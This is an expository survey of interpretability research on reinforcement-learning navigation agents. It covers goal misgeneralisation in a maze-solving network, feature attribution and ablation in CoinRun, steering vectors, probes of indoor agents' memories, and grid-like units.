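Games make it fairly easy to examine how a network processes images, because a researcher can move only one object on the screen and record which activations change. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* with a network that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. At each step it receives the whole maze as a 64-by-64 colour image and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. It has no memory, and the task requires none because the image shows everything. The lack of memory removes one of the main obstacles to writing rules for a navigation agent.

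### Cheese near one corner

In an earlier experiment, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network on 100,000 randomly generated mazes. They deliberately kept the cheese within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. The mouse started at the bottom left and earned a reward for reaching the cheese. In these mazes, a mouse that heads for the top right and turns towards the cheese only when it gets there does about as well as one that heads for the cheese from the start.

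When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still moved competently. It went to the cheese in some mazes, towards the top-right corner in others, and occasionally to neither. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to reach something other than what the reward was for. In an ordinary failure, the mouse would get stuck or wander.

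The researchers trained 15 maze-solving networks, varying the region where cheese could appear during training from a single corner square to fifteen by fifteen squares. The network trained with cheese only in the corner square went there and ignored cheese anywhere else. Networks trained with larger regions found cheese placed elsewhere more often, but the corner still influenced them unless the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because in a five-by-five region reaching the corner is not enough to earn the reward.

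"Go to the cheese" is therefore a good rule for the five-by-five network in its training mazes but unreliable elsewhere. Mini and colleagues looked for a better one.

### A rule for the fork in the maze

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same and split at a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. They collected about 5,000 runs in mazes with a decision square and with cheese outside the training region, then tried to predict from the maze alone whether the mouse would reach the cheese.

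Their rule uses three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right corner, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the corridors
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

The longer each distance is, the less likely the mouse is to go for the cheese. Logistic regression, which weights the distances by fitted coefficients, adds them up and converts the sum to a probability, predicted correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes not used in the fitting. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4 per cent, so the regression makes a little over a third fewer errors.

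Because the mouse samples its actions, no rule based only on the maze could be right every time. The result is still modest for a translation, since the rule makes only one prediction per maze, at the fork, and ignores every other step. Adding three more distances raised the accuracy only to 84.1 per cent, and the signs of their coefficients changed from one fit to another, so they had no clear meaning.

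The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is the most interesting part of the rule, because an agent that planned the shortest route would use only the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall is close in a straight line but could be thirty steps away. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the mouse partly because it is close in the image. The evidence for this effect is weaker than the evidence for the effects of the other two distances. They describe the sign of the coefficient as stable, but it is positive in their fit with all six distances and negative in their fit with three. It is also zero or positive in four of the 13 networks they compared. They are themselves more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

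### Eleven channels that track the cheese

To see what produces these choices, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. When they moved the cheese around a maze, the positive values in channel 55 appeared wherever the cheese was. They identified 11 such channels by eye.

To find out whether these channels affect what the mouse does, they *resampled* the activations:

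1. Run the network on maze A and note its most likely action at the decision square.
2. Run it on a different maze, B, and record the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again, but replace the activations of those channels with the ones from maze B.
4. Check whether the most likely action has changed.

If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved when its position differs between the two mazes, and should make no difference when the position is the same. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The first figure need not be close to 100, because the new position often calls for the same step and the mouse sometimes ignores the cheese. The 11 per cent is more of a problem for the label,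 because it should have been close to zero.

A second measurement makes the problem clearer. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and repeated the test with 11 other channels picked at random:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

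The position of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the others, as the label predicts. But replacing the cheese-tracking channels has about 70 per cent of its full effect even when the cheese has not moved, so these channels must also carry other information, perhaps about the walls. Mini and colleagues say the result is somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They add that an average over all squares can hide a few large changes at important forks.

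### Moving the mouse with one number

If the rest of the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, writing a false position into that channel should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's activations to +5.5, a value they had tuned on a single maze, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited position and ignored the real cheese. The edit sometimes failed, especially for targets far from the usual route to the top-right corner.

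To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and used each square in turn as the target. For each target, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the direct route (the nth root of the product of n probabilities). This gives a typical probability per step, so long and short routes can be compared. In 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, each by a smaller amount. If every step had these probabilities, editing all 11 channels would about double the chance of following a ten-step route without a wrong move, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. The mouse reaches its target more often than that because it can still arrive after a detour.

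Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which shows that the 11 channels are only part of the mechanism. If all information about the cheese passed through them, a correct edit would give the later layers everything that real cheese does, and the mouse would behave the same way in both cases. Some of the information probably affects the mouse's actions through other channels that nobody had identified.

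Part of the gap may also arise because the edit only crudely imitates real cheese. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of values in each channel, whereas the edit produces one high value, whose size the researchers chose by trial and error. The edit might therefore work less well even if the list of channels were complete. The experiment does not separate these two explanations. It also does not show how the later layers turn a position in channel 55 into a step up or to the right. Finding that out would require reading the weights, as researchers later did for a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

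### How far steering vectors transfer

Mini and colleagues also changed all 32,768 activations at once. To compute their "cheese vector", they ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step. At the starting square, this restores the activations of the maze without cheese. The activations are different on other squares, so the subtraction might not have worked there, but in 100 mazes it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese.

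A cheese vector from one maze also works in another, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Subtracting the vector therefore acts more like removing the cheese from that spot than like turning off the search for cheese. In many mazes, the mouse behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. This would also explain why *adding* the vector had no effect, since the cheese was already visible. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese led to different behaviour.

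A second vector draws the mouse to the top-right corner. To compute it, the researchers opened a path to a higher square at the top right of a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from those of the modified maze. This vector transfers more widely, but its effect varies. Turner, who supervised the project, took it from one maze and used it to send the mouse to the corner of another. In a third maze the effect was more like "go up, then right", and a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. A possible reason is that the vector partly encodes a place in the image, and small mazes have padding around them, so their corners appear in a different place from those of large mazes. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

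Turner also repeated the cheese-vector experiment on the sister networks with other cheese regions. It worked on all of those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although less cleanly on some, so the method doesn't depend on one particular network. It is limited as a source of rules because it can suppress the response to cheese without showing what that response consists of.

### Channels for "go up" and "go right"

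*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose an action. It took two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other, and rotated them to make eight. The activations of channel 121 added up to more than 35 in the two mazes where the way to the cheese was up, and to 10.4 or less in the other six.

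When the cheese was in the training region, a total above 30 meant that the way to it was almost certainly up, and the mouse went up. With the cheese elsewhere, such a total still sent the mouse up about 95 per cent of the time, but usually away from the cheese. Channel 73 does the same for "right". When its total was above 30 at a decision square outside the training conditions, the mouse went right 98 per cent of the time, although the cheese was to the right only 33 per cent of the time.

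This makes the channel hard to name. "The way to the cheese is up" is accurate in the training mazes, but "the way to the top-right corner is up" is often more accurate elsewhere. "Go up" fits both settings but leaves out the condition that a rule needs. Anyone who had labelled the channel from training mazes alone would have chosen the first name and had no reason to doubt it.

The project also tested whether the channel causes the mistake. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, where going up is rarely useful, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share of runs that reached the cheese from 40 to 52 per cent. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but setting it to zero is not a general fix, because other mazes may require going up. In one of the original mazes, the mouse would still have gone to the cheese after the researcher set 16 important channels to zero,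 so many other channels must contribute to the choice.

The author guesses that the network first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about cheese, and that training ended before the older habit had disappeared. Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this some indirect support. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them on a second object. After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of the first object, even when those features no longer brought any reward. The comparison is loose because the maze network had only one stage of training.

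Brown and Young also found a compact description of their agents' behaviour. They put two objects in each maze, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and gave every object a score for each agent. The probability of reaching one object rather than the other depends only on the difference between their scores. For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of cases. This was an easier task than the one on which the cheese rule scored 82.4 per cent, because it required predicting the more common outcome over 100 episodes rather than the outcome of a single run.

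Such scores do not carry over from one type of agent to another. Brown and Young's agents generally responded more to shape than to colour. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, which matched the original target only in colour, 89 per cent of the time.

The clean "go up" channel might also depend on the maze generator. In these mazes, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall. The student project suggests that less regular mazes might not produce such a channel. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the corner-cheese maze with randomly placed blocks, and that version could be used to test this.

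### Finding features in CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), published three years before the maze study, used a more systematic method than looking at channels by eye. It studied a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The network has five convolutional layers and no memory, and it fails about one level in 200. It outputs action probabilities and a *value*, an estimate of its chance of completing the level, with later success counting slightly less.

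The researchers wanted to know which activations in a hidden layer raise or lower the value. The simplest method multiplies each activation by the value's sensitivity to it, but the sensitivity can change as the activation grows. They therefore used *integrated gradients*, which scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual size and averages the sensitivity along the way:

attribution of unit i = aᵢ × (average of ∂V/∂aᵢ as the activations go from 0 to a)

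Suppose the value is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, so it equals 6. The sensitivity to the first activation equals the second activation, which grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5, so the first unit's attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The second unit's attribution is also 3, so the two sum to 6. The simpler method would give each unit 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the actual value.

Hilton and colleagues calculated these attributions for a few thousand game images and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table by combining a few recurring patterns. Each pattern was a weighted group of channels, although most consisted largely of one channel. To name a pattern, they looked at the patches of game images that activated it most strongly. In the third convolutional layer, they found patterns including coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

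The feature names are approximate. The game shows the character's speed in the top left of the image, and the coin feature also responded there when the character was running right at full speed. The network also made mistakes. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall activated the coin feature, and the network's value estimate rose from 95 to 98 per cent for one step.

An attribution can also mislead when two things usually appear together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If seeing the end should raise the value by 2 percentage points, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same total, but the second makes the wall look unfavorable.

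Langosco and colleagues showed a larger risk in reading such features as rules. They trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the end of the level, as in the normal game, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents generally ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made this much less common. They also found that the part of the network that estimates value and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin. The rule "coins raise the value" may therefore describe the value output correctly and still be wrong about what the agent does.

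### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues did test whether their features affect actions. To remove a feature, they edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received that feature's direction, v. In matrix form, they multiplied those weights by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which deletes the part of the activations that lies along v and keeps the rest. Since v was mostly a single channel, this nearly amounts to disconnecting that channel. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused each failure:

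| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to remove buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to remove left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible in the game | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaws about 34 times as dangerous but did not change how the agent handled enemies. The second also had some effect on right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can turn round. The researchers chose the edits based on the names, and the expected failures followed, which is good evidence that the names are broadly right.

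The last row shows how much of the buzzsaw detection the edit missed. An agent that could not detect buzzsaws at all would fail at them in about 32 per cent of levels, and the edited agent failed in about 13 per cent, so the edit removed only about 39 per cent of the network's ability to detect them. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 per cent at most before other abilities suffered. Hilton and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways to detect buzzsaws. The later maze experiment had the same problem, because real cheese had more effect than the edited channels. In both games, the researchers found a part of the mechanism that was easy to name but couldn't locate a substantial part of the rest.

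### Do readable features need varied levels?

CoinRun generates its levels at random, and Hilton and colleagues noticed that they could find readable features only in networks trained on many levels. They proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, which says that readable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training examples vary enough at that level of abstraction. A network trained on few game levels can memorise them, for example by using background objects to tell how far it is from the end. With many levels, it has to detect the things that matter in all of them, which are also the things people have names for.

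The network's layers fit this idea. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable layer is the one that detects objects. The game uses few visual patterns, and the early layers seemed mostly to contain memorised combinations of colours. Its rules never change, and the late layers contained mixtures that the researchers could not decipher.

They tested the hypothesis by training two networks for each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged separately how many of each network's features were interpretable. Averaging their results gives the following:

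| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Interpretability rises steeply as the number of training levels increases from 1,000 to 30,000, along with performance on unseen levels. The individual judgements are less reliable than the trend. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 53 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 9 per cent. The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

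The researchers tried to generate images that would strongly activate a given unit, a standard technique for image classifiers, but got only clouds of colour. Retraining the network on randomly generated graphics, which should have made the low-level patterns more varied, did not help. The researchers had also designed the network to be easier to read. The most important change was using five convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several. Some of the readability therefore came from the network's design rather than the levels.

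The maze network is only a partial fit. Its training mazes varied a great deal, but the cheese was always in a small region, and channel 55 still tracked it everywhere. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, which may be enough to explain this. The network's use of the channel, however, did not generalise.

A later agent is closer to the CoinRun design. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, describes a network with five convolutional layers, modelled on the one by Hilton and colleagues and trained on an unlimited supply of levels. The agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks and reach a gem. Some channels in the first layer responded to a single kind of object, like the cheese channels. In deeper layers, despite the variety in training, all the objects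 shared the same channels. When the researcher swapped the object at the end of a corridor, a channel's average activation followed almost the same course over the run, but at a higher or lower level.

In the clearest pattern, strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and they rose to near zero as it collected each object. In a test maze with four arms and no locks, setting the activations for three of the arms to zero sent the agent into the fourth every time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer also changed its target. Before the change, the agent went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. Afterwards, it went to the green key in 94 per cent, probably because higher activations resemble those at a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone.

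"Negative values mark places still to visit" is a readable description, so this network does not refute the diversity hypothesis. But a search for one channel per object would have missed this pattern, and most of the results come from a single saved version of one network. The thesis also used linear probes, which identified the agent's current target much more accurately (up to 99 per cent) than the direction of its next move (at most 67 per cent).

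Sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects in the Heist agent. Their features responded to several objects at different strengths, as the original channels had. The autoencoders were more useful in transformers trained to solve mazes, where earlier researchers had struggled to change behaviour by editing features found with linear probes. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders and then decision trees to identify the features that represent open connections in the maze. In one transformer, each connection had a single feature of its own.

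## Indoor agents: what can be decoded from their memory

Both game networks choose each action from the current image alone. An agent in an unfamiliar building sees at most one room at a time, so its hidden state has to store what it has learned about the other rooms. If that hidden state contains a map, part of the translation into rules is easier, because conditions such as "the corridor on the left leads towards the goal" are statements about a map. Researchers have looked for such a map mainly with probes, and the clearest results come from agents that cannot see.

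### A collision sensor in ten units

Wijmans and colleagues deliberately gave their agents no vision, only a sense of their own motion, so the agents had to rely on memory to locate walls. An agent with a camera could instead recognise landmarks or steer around what it sees. The blind agents still nearly always reached the goal, over distances of up to 30 metres, and their SPL (success weighted by path length) was 62.9 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the Bug algorithm.

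The memory of such an agent has 3,072 units, because each of its three LSTM layers stores two sets of 512 values. The agent can detect a collision when it tries to move 25 centimetres and its position changes by less. The linear probe that recognised collisions with 98 per cent accuracy read the whole memory. After retraining with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, the probe still reached 96 per cent using only the ten units with the largest weights. Plotted in two dimensions, the activations of these ten units fell into four groups: one for collisions, one for forward moves without a collision, and two for turns.

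Part of this memory can therefore be read as "the last step hit a wall", and an agent that follows walls by bumping into them needs this information. But the researchers did not disable the ten units to see whether the wall-following stopped, so the units' role in that behavior remains a plausible guess.

The agents also use much older information, from up to about 1,000 steps back, over which an agent travels 89 metres on average. To test this, the researchers erased an agent's memory and rebuilt it from only the most recent steps. This method is a little unfair, because it makes the agent act as if it had started the episode partway along its route, where it might have behaved differently. Agents trained with limited memory from the outset did better at each limit. But even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was feasible to train, they fell short of an agent with unlimited memory.

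### Transplanting a memory

To find out what the long memory contains, Wijmans and colleagues let a blind agent walk from a start S to a goal T, then copied its final hidden state into a second blind agent standing at S. The second agent had the same design and had trained in other buildings with memories copied in this way. It reached T with an SPL of 85.0 per cent, about the same as the best agents with cameras.

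Comparing this with the first agent's 62.9 per cent overstates what the memory contributes. The researchers left out the episodes the first agent had failed, and its SPL over the rest works out at about 66 per cent. A fairer comparison is with second agents that trained in the same way but started with an empty memory. They scored about 72 per cent, 13 points lower than those given the first agent's memory. In another control, the researchers moved an untrained network with random weights along the first agent's path and transplanted the resulting memory. It helped no more than an empty one, so the LSTM's design does not by itself produce a useful record of a journey.

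The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return trip from T to S, which a stored list of turns would not easily explain. The second agent's paths also differed from the first agent's. In 216 hand-labelled episodes, 62 per cent of the first agent's journeys included at least one detour that looped back on itself, and a detour took 101 steps on average. The second agent tended to skip these detours, and it crossed floor that the first agent had never touched. Where the first agent had done worse than average, the second agent's path ran an average of 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. A version that received only the memory and its own previous action, with no position readings, often completed trips of up to 5 metres.

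This is strong evidence that the memory holds spatial information an agent can act on, but weaker evidence about the agent that produced the memory. The second agent was itself trained at length to read such memories, so it works like a very flexible probe and might use information that the first agent stored but never needed. The test with limited memory showed that the first agent depends on its long memory, but none of the experiments identifies which part of the contents it depends on.

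### Drawing a floor plan from the hidden state

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final hidden state. The decoder marked each grid square within 2.5 metres of the places the agent had visited as free or blocked. They scored the plans by *intersection over union*. For free floor, this is the number of squares free in both the true and decoded plans, divided by the number free in either.

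In buildings new to both the agent and the decoder, plans decoded from trained agents' memories overlapped the true plans by an average of 32.5 per cent. Memories from an untrained network gave 12.5 per cent. If each plan has 100 free squares, an overlap of 32.5 per cent means that 49 squares match, out of 151 that are free in at least one plan. An overlap of 12.5 per cent means that about 22 match.

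Some of what the decoder draws comes from its own training. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, which was a reasonable guess in a house but not something the agent could have sensed. But both decoders could learn such patterns from the training buildings, so the 20-point difference between them must come from the memories.

Another decoder estimated from the agent's memory where it had been 100 steps earlier. It was off by 1.0 metre on average, compared with 3.2 metres when given the memory of an unrelated journey. Its errors were larger for positions on detours, which suggests that the agent keeps less about loops that led nowhere. This makes rules harder to write, because a rule like "do not try the left branch again" requires a record that the branch failed. The agent may keep that conclusion after losing the path, but decoding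 positions cannot show whether it does.

Predictions of the agent's *future* position were better than chance ten steps ahead but not over much longer distances. The largest errors came when the agent had to turn back. Its memory did not indicate this in advance, presumably because an agent with that information would have taken another route.

Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the agent learns to build its map or what else it stores. A decoder shows which memory goes with which floor plan, but translating the agent into rules would also require knowing how each new position reading updates the map and how the map leads to a turn.

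### The missing map in agents with depth cameras

The researchers repeated the map test on an agent with a depth camera, one that navigates almost perfectly. They expected that an agent with more information would have at least as good a map, but the two measures they used disagreed:

| Source of the memory | Overlap with the true plan | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent with depth camera | 40.1% | 61.8% |
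| Untrained network | 42.9% | 53.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of free squares marked correctly and the share of blocked squares marked correctly, so a decoder with no information about the layout scores 50 per cent. Overlap has no such fixed baseline. If 43 per cent of the squares were free, a decoder that marked every square as free would get an overlap of 43 per cent and a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent. The untrained network's scores are similar. If they arise in this way, the trained agent's balanced accuracy of 61.8 per cent is more informative than its overlap, and it suggests that the agent's memory contains some information about the layout, but not much.

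Wijmans and colleagues find no convincing evidence either way on whether agents with cameras store a map in memory. They suspect that agents learn an easy solution when one exists, and that an agent that can see the walls has little need to remember them. The memory might also hold something sparser than a floor plan, such as a graph of which places connect, with the camera supplying the detail. Their decoder would not detect such a graph. The transplant experiment cannot settle the question because an agent with a camera already takes nearly the shortest path, which leaves a second agent little room to improve.

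This negative result matters more for translating a working robot's policy than the maps in blind agents do, because most such robots have cameras. Later work with a real robot is more encouraging about the immediate surroundings. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) decoded a map of the surrounding 3-by-3-metre area from the memory of an agent with a camera and a range sensor, along with the agent's positions in the near future. They found no evidence of correct long-term plans. A map of that size mostly covers what the sensors can detect now or detected a moment ago, so it is much less than a plan of a building. The main text also doesn't compare the results with those from an untrained network, and that comparison removed much of the apparent evidence in the case of the depth-camera agent.

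### Boosted-tree probes and SHAP scores

Dwivedi and colleagues' system, iSEE, tests whether an agent's memory contains particular facts rather than a full map. These facts include the distance to the target, whether the target is visible, how far the agent is from its starting point, which nearby spots it could reach, and whether it has been in a place before. The simulator provides the true values. The agents moved through simulated rooms with a camera and a recurrent memory of 512 units. Some looked for a named object, and others headed for a point whose distance and direction they received at every step.

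Capable agents rarely collide or revisit places, so the researchers had a person record about 100 episodes with deliberate collisions and repeat visits, and moved every network along them. This makes the networks easy to compare, but many of the memories probed come from situations the agents would seldom have got into by themselves.

The probes were gradient-boosted trees. Each probe is a series of decision trees, where each new tree is trained to predict the errors left by the earlier ones, and the probe's answer is the sum of their outputs. Such a probe can find facts that depend on thresholds or on combinations of units, which a linear probe would miss. This flexibility also lets it work out facts that the agent itself never computes.

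The next step ranks the units by how much the probe relies on them, using a score called SHAP. The score comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. For a single example, it adds the units to the probe one at a time, records how far the prediction moves when unit i joins, and averages this over every possible order:

SHAP score of unit i = average over all orders of [f(earlier units and i) − f(earlier units)]

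Here f is the expected prediction when only the listed units are known. Suppose a probe estimates the distance to the target from two units, A and B. The expected prediction is 5 metres with neither unit known, 3 metres with A alone, 4 metres with B alone and 1 metre with both. If A comes first, A changes the prediction by −2 and B then changes it by another −2. If B comes first, B changes it by −1 and A by −3. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of −2.5 for A and −1.5 for B, which add up to the full change of −4. With 512 units there are too many orders to enumerate, but a shortcut for tree models computes the exact scores quickly. Units are then ranked by their average absolute score over many examples.

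This calculation does not use the agent's choice of action. A high score means that the probe relies on a unit, which is a reason to test whether the agent relies on it too.

### What untrained networks already contain

In the better of the two object-finding agents, which found its target in 45.8 per cent of episodes, the probe predicted fairly well whether the spot directly ahead was reachable. Given one reachable and one blocked spot, it would score the reachable one higher about 75 per cent of the time. It did worse for spots behind the agent. Probes of a much weaker agent, and of two networks whose memories had random weights, performed far worse, so training on the task seems to have put this information in the agent's memory.

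For the agents that headed for a point, however, probes could predict reachability from untrained networks too. To find out why, Dwivedi and colleagues removed one input at a time. When the agent received only the distance and direction to the target, the probes did best on spots behind it, probably because a change in these readings means the agent has just moved, so the place it came from must be reachable. The probes did best on spots in front of the agent when it had only the camera.

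Even random weights pass on much of their input in scrambled form, and a flexible probe can unscramble some of it. One pair of "untrained" networks had an image encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs, so only the memory was random. Navigation training did not improve how well reachability could be read from images in that pair, but it did in the pair whose simple encoder started from random weights.

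Training can also make facts harder to decode. When the point-seeking agents received only the target readings, probes decoded past visits and collisions slightly more easily from the untrained networks than from the trained ones. In the object-finding agents, collisions were hard to decode from any of the four networks. The contrast with the blind agents' 98 per cent fits the idea that agents remember what their sensors do not detect, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different simulators, journeys and probes.

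### Removing the units that the probes pointed to

Dwivedi and colleagues then disabled units in the object-finding agent, again holding each one at its average value. Disabling the ten units that ranked highest for "the target is visible" cut SPL sharply, while disabling 50 random units made little difference. The agent also failed more often as they disabled more of the target units. These results support the simple claim that the agent uses a small group of units to recognise its target, and they are about the strongest evidence in the study.

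Removing the units for "the way ahead is reachable" lowered SPL, meaning the agent took longer routes, but raised its success rate. The researchers suggest that the agent explored more. It had failed in more than half its episodes with those units intact, so extra wandering could plausibly help it find the target. But someone who had used the probe results to write the rule "if the way ahead is blocked, turn" would have predicted more failures. The probe identified information that these units carry, but a rule must also specify what the agent does with it.

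The study also tested the units that ranked as irrelevant to every fact the agents had learned:

| Share of "irrelevant" units removed | Object-finding agent: success | SPL | Point-seeking agent: success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 22.7% | 87.9% | 71.4% |
| 25% | 44.5% | 22.5% | 86.5% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 41.9% | 20.4% | 57.8% | 31.4% |

In the point-seeking agent, removing half of these units cut SPL by more than half. Removing them should have had no effect if the list of facts had been complete, and Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that they had not covered all the concepts the agents use. The missing information could instead be something on the list that is spread so thinly over many units that none of them ranks high. Holding so many units at their averages could also disrupt the network whatever they encode. Under any of these explanations, a set of rules built from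 the named units would leave out something the agent needs.

### A probe that pointed to the wrong fact

The most instructive result concerns distance from the start. When Dwivedi and colleagues disabled the 50 top-ranked units, the agent failed because six of them carried the distance to the target. Probes could also read distance from the start from the trained point-seeking agents but not from the untrained ones, so it passed the control that reachability had failed. Anyone who overlooked the six units could easily conclude from these two tests that the agent navigates by keeping track of how far it has come.

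The individual units did not support this. The top-ranked unit had a variance of only 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, so it typically differed from its average by about 0.00007. A decision tree can use differences that small because it only checks whether a value is above a threshold. The layer that chooses the agent's action multiplies the value by a weight, so a change of 0.00007 has no noticeable effect unless the weight is enormous. The probe could therefore rely on a unit that was nearly useless to the agent.

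Units that carry the distance to the *target* ranked lower. They help the probe because the two distances are related. If the target is 5 metres from the start and the agent walks straight towards it, after 2 metres it has 3 metres left, and the probe can recover the 2 from the 3 without the agent having to make that calculation.

The agent failed because it had lost track of its target, and the probe for distance from the start had mislabeled the six responsible units as distance units. The researchers do not report removing only the other 44, which would have shown whether the agent uses distance from the start.

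Neither safeguard detected the mistake, which was in the label given to those 50 units. The untrained control could show that training had changed the memory, and the removal test could show that the units held something important. The researchers found the mistake only because they had also ranked the units for a related fact and could compare the two lists. They would have missed an overlap with a fact they hadn't thought to test.

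### Grid-like units

Researchers also name units by comparing them with cells in animal brains. Mammals have *grid cells*, neurons that each become active at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. DeepMind (2018) reported similar units in an artificial agent. Its researchers first trained a recurrent network in *path integration*, tracking one's position from one's own movements, and some of the network's units developed grid-like patterns. They then built this network into a navigation agent, which took shortcuts when new routes opened. When they silenced the grid-like units, the agent navigated worse, and its internal estimates of the distance and direction to the goal became less accurate.

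That experiment links a recognisable kind of unit to quantities that a rule could use. The link doesn't depend on the patterns being true grids, which other researchers have questioned. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid-cell theory, mentions the concern that the units are no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Smoothing noise over a floor plan produces blobs of similar size and fairly even spacing, and some will resemble a lattice by chance. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the patterns in DeepMind's network change with training settings such as the learning rate, and that a navigation network without any memory can develop square grids.

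Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how often path integration leads to grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the type of network, the training algorithm and how the network had to report its position. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers counted any network with even one such unit and concentrated on settings that had produced grids before.

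Whether grids developed depended mostly on how the network had to report its position. Networks developed no grids when they had to output coordinates, or when each output was a simple bump, highest at one spot on the floor and fading with distance. Grids appeared only when each output was a narrow bump minus a wider one, which surrounds the peak with a ring of negative values, and only for a particular balance between the two. In a search of 1,086 runs close to that balance, one run matched the best grids, but two others with the same settings and different random seeds did not.

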